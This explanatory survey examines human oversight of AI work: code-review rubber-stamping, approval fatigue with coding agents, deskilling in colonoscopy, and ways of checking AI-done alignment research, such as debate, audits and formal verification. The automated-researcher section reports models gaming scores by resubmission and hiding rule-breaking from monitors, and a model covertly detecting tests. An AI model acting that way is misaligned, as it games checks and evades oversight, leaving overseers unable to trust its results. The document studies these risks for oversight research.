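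Experts thought that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But the freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people talked to a weaker model about similar questions. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

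Together, the experiments support a limited form of the distinction. Evidence helps when people can use it to settle the question themselves, as they often could when they had a quotation and a single factual sentence to check. A source or research question is much less useful to people who can't tell whether it settles the matter, and may only make them more confident.

Researchers could measure this because they knew which answers were wrong. An ordinary record of approvals doesn't contain that information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if a record lists only what a person accepted or rejected, no one can tell from it whether that person checked carefully or was *rubber-stamping*, which means approving work without examining it enough to find its errors.

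## Human review and skill in workplaces that use AI

Software teams keep unusually good records of how they check work. A developer submits each proposed code change as a *pull request*. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it before somebody *merges* it into the product. These records let researchers follow the same reviewers for months as AI takes over writing the code, but they don't show which approved changes were faulty.

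### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of changes they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached its target and labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

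| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of changes tripled, people still commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

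The share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and these measures also miss service failures and code that has become harder to maintain.

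### Conflicting records from public code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and people had helped review only about 16%.

The gap in human review between AI-written and human-written code almost disappears within projects that received both kinds of change, where people helped review 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. This suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to neglect of AI-written code in particular. However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A developer may also have read the code before submitting it, which would leave no record.

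Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged AI-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But for 40% of AI-written changes, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

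Individual reviewers may still become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes in 2025. The share of their reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

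Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents' developers released updates during the year. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so careful reviewers could have produced the same figures if the code was improving. Reviewers also don't accept everything AI submits. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites a finding that, in the dataset Yu and colleagues used, AI-written changes were significantly less likely to be merged than human-written ones.

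### How review becomes a formality

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Their answers suggest how required reviews can become rubber-stamping without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. The table compares developers' experience now with their experience before AI-assisted coding, and leaves out respondents who reported no change.

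| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify the change | 49% | 26% |

At the company with the doubling target, reviewers had twice as many changes to review, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer spending the same hours on review would have less than a third as much time per line. Authors waiting for approval add to the pressure. One interviewee said of them, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

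Reviewers used to save time by reading a reliable colleague's code less closely. That is riskier if they don't know whether the colleague has read it. In ordep.dev's *Trust signals are broken*, an engineer describes approving a mostly AI-written change with a clean structure, clear documentation and more tests than anyone would write by hand. The change broke the team's pre-release test system because the code relied on a wrong assumption. Such polish used to take effort, so it was some evidence that the author understood the problem.

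When most code changes are fine, careful reading seldom turns up a fault, and a reviewer who skips it seldom sees consequences. An AI summary makes careful reading easier to skip. Of the developers who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change or decide where to look. One developer has AI agents collect and rank comments on many changes in a single report, which he then works through. The report can direct his attention to serious problems only if the agents found them.

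In a survey of developers, those who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up than those who didn't, although 78% of users thought it had improved their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and the survey measured their opinions, not how many faults they missed.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents can also ask for approval while they work. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

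The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If five requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only those five would approve 99.5%, and a user who read nothing would approve 100%. Users may also reject a plan only because they wanted something else.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the agent's approval requests or told it to stop asking about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

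In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most requests for user approval with an AI classifier that blocks actions it judges dangerous. In its test with planted commands, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones and the classifier stopped 89%, though the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

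Anthropic published these figures to justify the change but still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves. For other actions the classifier allows, the last check is now usually an AI model's verdict.

### Whether doctors lose skill

People who use AI for a task may also become worse at doing it without AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

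Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the fall and suspected that over-reliance on AI had caused it, according to Fortune (2025).

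The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The earlier and later patients differed. More of the later ones were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, but other differences may have lowered it. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

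*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a literature search found no other direct evidence, but at least two other studies have addressed the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

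| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI, before using it | Detection without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically clear. The three less experienced doctors who started with the lowest detection rates each did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the rise almost disappeared. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish study suggests. The evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker because of those small numbers.

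*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no clear change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes this as reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

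Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility in colonoscopy, but it has not been established. Checking a program or a mathematical definition depends more on understanding and less on visual attention, so evidence for or against skill loss in colonoscopy may not apply to that work.

### Training new experts

Even if today's experts keep their skills, somebody has to train their successors. In software, some of this training used to happen in code review. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half also found reviews less useful for learning new ways to write code. If a developer simply passes a reviewer's comments to an AI agent, the reviewer is correcting the agent, and the developer may learn nothing.

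Mathematics needs people who can read formal statements, because a kernel can't check whether a definition is the intended one. Mathlib relies on reviewers to read proposed additions before they enter the library, and the Lean and Mathlib community blog links to an account of a 2026 bootcamp for these reviewers. But AI can increase the amount of formal mathematics much faster than training can add reviewers. Taylor describes a colleague, Lukas Liehr, who had no experience with Lean before March 2026 and has since produced several million lines with AI, compared with about 2.5 million lines in all of Mathlib.

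Mathematicians seem to learn to read Lean fairly quickly. Taylor's ten hours of classes took place in autumn 2025, before AI could formalize his papers, and students learned to write proofs themselves. Liehr began once AI could write the code and became fluent within weeks. But Taylor and Liehr were both research mathematicians who could already judge whether a statement expressed the theorem they meant.

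Students who leave proofs to AI from the start may not develop that judgement. AI has been able to formalize research papers for less than a year, so it is too early to know how these students will turn out. Taylor, who mostly lets AI write his Lean code, thinks that directing the formalization of a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, partly because the person has to find the best way to state it. Checking AI-written statements takes much the same skill.

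The Norwegian trial offers some evidence about learners in another field. AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. After they stopped using it, they were not clearly better than before, so they had not gained a lasting skill from it.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects. They tested none of these measures. A long run of approvals could also come from a careful reviewer of good code, so whoever rechecks it would have to examine the code changes.

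A company could mix known faults, called *seeded errors*, into real work and count how many each reviewer catches, which approval records don't show. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in this way, and testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The test shows that seeded errors can reveal fading attention, but not that they prevent it, because the testers didn't know which behaviour Anthropic was measuring.

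In a *blind first reading*, reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. All the physicians in Chanda's experiment did this, and some still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether they would have done worse that way.

Limiting the number of changes per reviewer would leave more time for each change, but the rest would have to wait or go unreviewed. In their study, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey favoured having authors check their own changes with AI before submitting them. Neither study compared teams that had adopted these measures with teams that hadn't.

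The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether regular practice without AI counters loss of skill. The Polish and Japanese centres both kept doing some colonoscopies without AI after introducing it. Detection in those colonoscopies fell in Poland, but in Japan it rose among the stronger doctors and did not clearly change among the others.

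## Checking alignment research done by AI

People who review alignment research are short of time too, and no program can do much of this checking for them. Suppose an AI model develops a training method and reports that the method makes other models more honest, and that a company can therefore safely release its next model. Reviewers would have to check the parts of this report in different ways.

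| Claim | How people can check it |
|---|---|
| A theorem about the method is true | Run a proof checker and read the formal statement |
| The code produces the published results | Run it again |
| The trained model scores 90% on an honesty benchmark | Compare its answers with the answer key |
| The benchmark measures honesty | Judgement |
| Together with forty other results, this shows that the new model is safe to release | Judgement |

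### Why errors made by AI may be harder to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. Each round ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers argue that these assessments could be badly wrong even if no AI model tries to sabotage the research.

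Researchers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Instead, they test things like its honesty in conversation and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Later experiments usually expose a wrong judgement in physics, but in alignment people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

Combining test results is also difficult. Suppose ten tests each have an even chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and fail when it is false, they all miss the model at least 10% of the time. An overall assessment that treats the tests as independent could therefore be far too optimistic, even if every test report is accurate.

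Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find them harder to catch in AI research:

1. **Optimisation pressure:** Training favours work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
2. **Alien mistakes:** AI agents make errors that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.
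3. **Correlated research:** Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors.
4. **Volume:** An assessment that draws on many more results can contain more hidden connections between them.
5. **Arguments people can't evaluate:** Making very capable AI safe may require reasoning that no human can follow.

Experiments support some of these reasons. In Wen's 2024 study, training a model on human approval made people accept more of its wrong answers, and AI judges from different companies often make the same errors. The fifth reason is a prediction about future research. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how many more errors would get through, so their argument is a reason to doubt reassuring assessments in general but isn't evidence that any particular one is wrong.

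### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some alignment research can be scored by a program. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week, and the agents closed 97% after five more days. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

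*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader study from an Anthropic research programme. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes. Other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for rule-breaking and compared it with the paper.

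A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and the operating system kept one more benchmark hidden from them. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a benchmark from 40% to 70% counted as 50%. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall.

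The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap, with deception at 82%. The top method for every failure also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

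Chen and colleagues also had AI monitors look for cheating in all 1,601 runs, and excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the model had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In some runs, it tried to hide a rule-breaking step from automated review. None of the reported methods came from an excluded run. But the 2.4% includes only cases the monitors caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had done the research, also confirmed each case.

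Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They accept that the argument doesn't extend to research without such a measure. The argument holds for benchmarks with fixed answers, because a persuasive paper can't raise the score. But AI models graded the answers on some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the simulated conversations used in further tests.

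People also had to choose the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate before including it. Even a pass on a simple numerical test needed interpretation. All ten reported methods passed a check for damage to the model's general abilities, but they all lowered its score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The samples were so small that the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

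### Judging the work or judging its maker

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims. Someone who can't follow them can still consider the authors' reputation and whether other experts reviewed the book.

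Most real judgements combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent, so what people can learn from an output depends on what its maker could have faked.

If a sound kernel accepts a proof, reviewers don't need to trust whoever wrote it. But when they review an argument that a test measures honesty, they need some reason to believe that the author is trying to get it right, because they may notice an unintentional mistake but miss one that the author has hidden carefully. They often have reasons to believe this of a human colleague, but fewer to believe it of an AI model. If they can't judge the argument at all, they have to rely entirely on their trust in the model and in the people who trained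 it.

Carlsmith expects AI to do alignment research most safely where experiments or mathematics can test the results. This work could then improve methods for evaluating more conceptual research, which people can only assess by thinking about it. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still check. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check.

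That inference fails if the model behaves differently during tests. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an examination of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found signs that the model had detected the test in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

### Debate before a human judge

People who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge one small part of it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a kind of interactive proof in which the verifier is a person and a second AI model looks for mistakes. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

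Suppose one model, Alice, claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Alice must then say how many there are in each half. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's counts has to be too high. The other model, Bob, picks a half where Alice's count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half and give a count for each part. After about seven rounds, they disagree about a single number, such as 49, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to know that 49 is 7 × 7. For a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

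Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate before a fast, simple judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover. A judge who saw only one model's answer and supporting evidence could settle only questions whose answers have short proofs that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, because they don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* adds that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this assumption may be unrealistic.

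Bob also has to find the mistake. In a 2020 post, *Debate Update*, Beth Barnes reported experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, a problem called *obfuscated arguments*.

For example, Alice might claim that 8,051 is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains one. Bob can show with a quick test that 8,051 isn't prime, but to pick the range that contains a factor, Bob has to find 83 or 97. That is easy for a number this small, but if the factors were primes several hundred digits long, neither model could find them with known methods in any practical amount of time. Both could still detect that the argument contained an error, but Bob couldn't point to it.

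Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to:

1. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person judges the last one directly.

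Alice gains points for finding errors in Bob's probabilities and loses points for false accusations. Suppose one of 100 ranges contains a factor. Bob can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 99%. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without one. Bob's estimate is then wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing from the deception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low in this way without vastly more computing power.

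However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving its parts low probabilities. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But in a proof with 1,000 steps, any one of which could ruin it, ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Lean could check mathematical claims, leaving debate for less precise ones.

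The July 2026 version of their paper notes that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. By contrast, Lean has checked a theorem about a different debate protocol, the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness but not how much memory it needs. Neither theorem shows that real people judge well enough for debate to work.

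Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said the new rules don't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Honest arguments can be unstable too, and the rules would reject those that are. In the same comments, Irving acknowledged that biased human judges are a serious problem and that people like to believe new safety schemes will work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error by including in its guarantee a limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, but that limit has to be supplied for each application.

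Experiments have given mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models under prover-estimator rules and found that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary debates about little-known scientific developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but hearing from a single AI adviser didn't improve it.

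People chose between two statements, so an accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. The improvement is still evidence that debate can correct mistakes, because the experiment deliberately included many people who started with a false belief. Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable improvement, so replacing the human judge with a model is risky. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate worked best, but that all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

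### Random audits

Reviewers can also check a random sample instead of relying on an opponent to find the error. If 1% of the items in a large body of work contain an error, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. So if reviewers check 300 random items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. The same sample size works whether there are ten thousand items or ten million.

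That would help at the scale Lermen describes, where 10,000 AI agents produce about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. But a 1% error rate may be too high. If a safety assessment depends on 100 results, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong.

Lowering the limit to one error in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 items and finding no errors. If an expert needs an hour per item, the smaller audit takes one person about two months and the larger one about 15 years.

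The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 300 items puts an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate, instead of 1%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no sample is large enough to show how common it is. This is a serious weakness if training has concentrated errors among the kinds that people miss. Auditors could measure their detection rate by planting errors in the sample, but only for kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

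The items must also be chosen at random, after the work is finished, so that an AI model can't take more care over the ones auditors will see. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers for people to assess, but point out that people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

### Guaranteed safe AI

An audit limits the number of errors but can't rule out a single disastrous one. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to come closer to proof. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

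For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would require blood sugar to stay above a dangerously low level. If a small program could check the verifier's proof that the system meets the specification, people wouldn't have to trust the AI system that controls the pump or the one that found the proof.

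The main objection, which Fetzer made to program verification, is that the proof covers only a model of the world. If the model left out the effect of a fever, an insulin pump could harm a feverish patient even though the proof was correct. Engineers could allow for a range of responses to insulin and switch the pump to a safe mode when blood sugar differs from the model's predictions. These precautions are practical for a pump because doctors can measure blood sugar and know roughly what affects it.

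Proving that an AI system that advises millions of people is safe would require a world model that includes how those people react and a specification that defines harm to them. Nobody knows how to write either accurately enough. AI might write a much more detailed world model than people could, but a proof checker couldn't verify that the model was accurate. People would have to test its predictions, and they couldn't safely test predictions about catastrophes by causing them.
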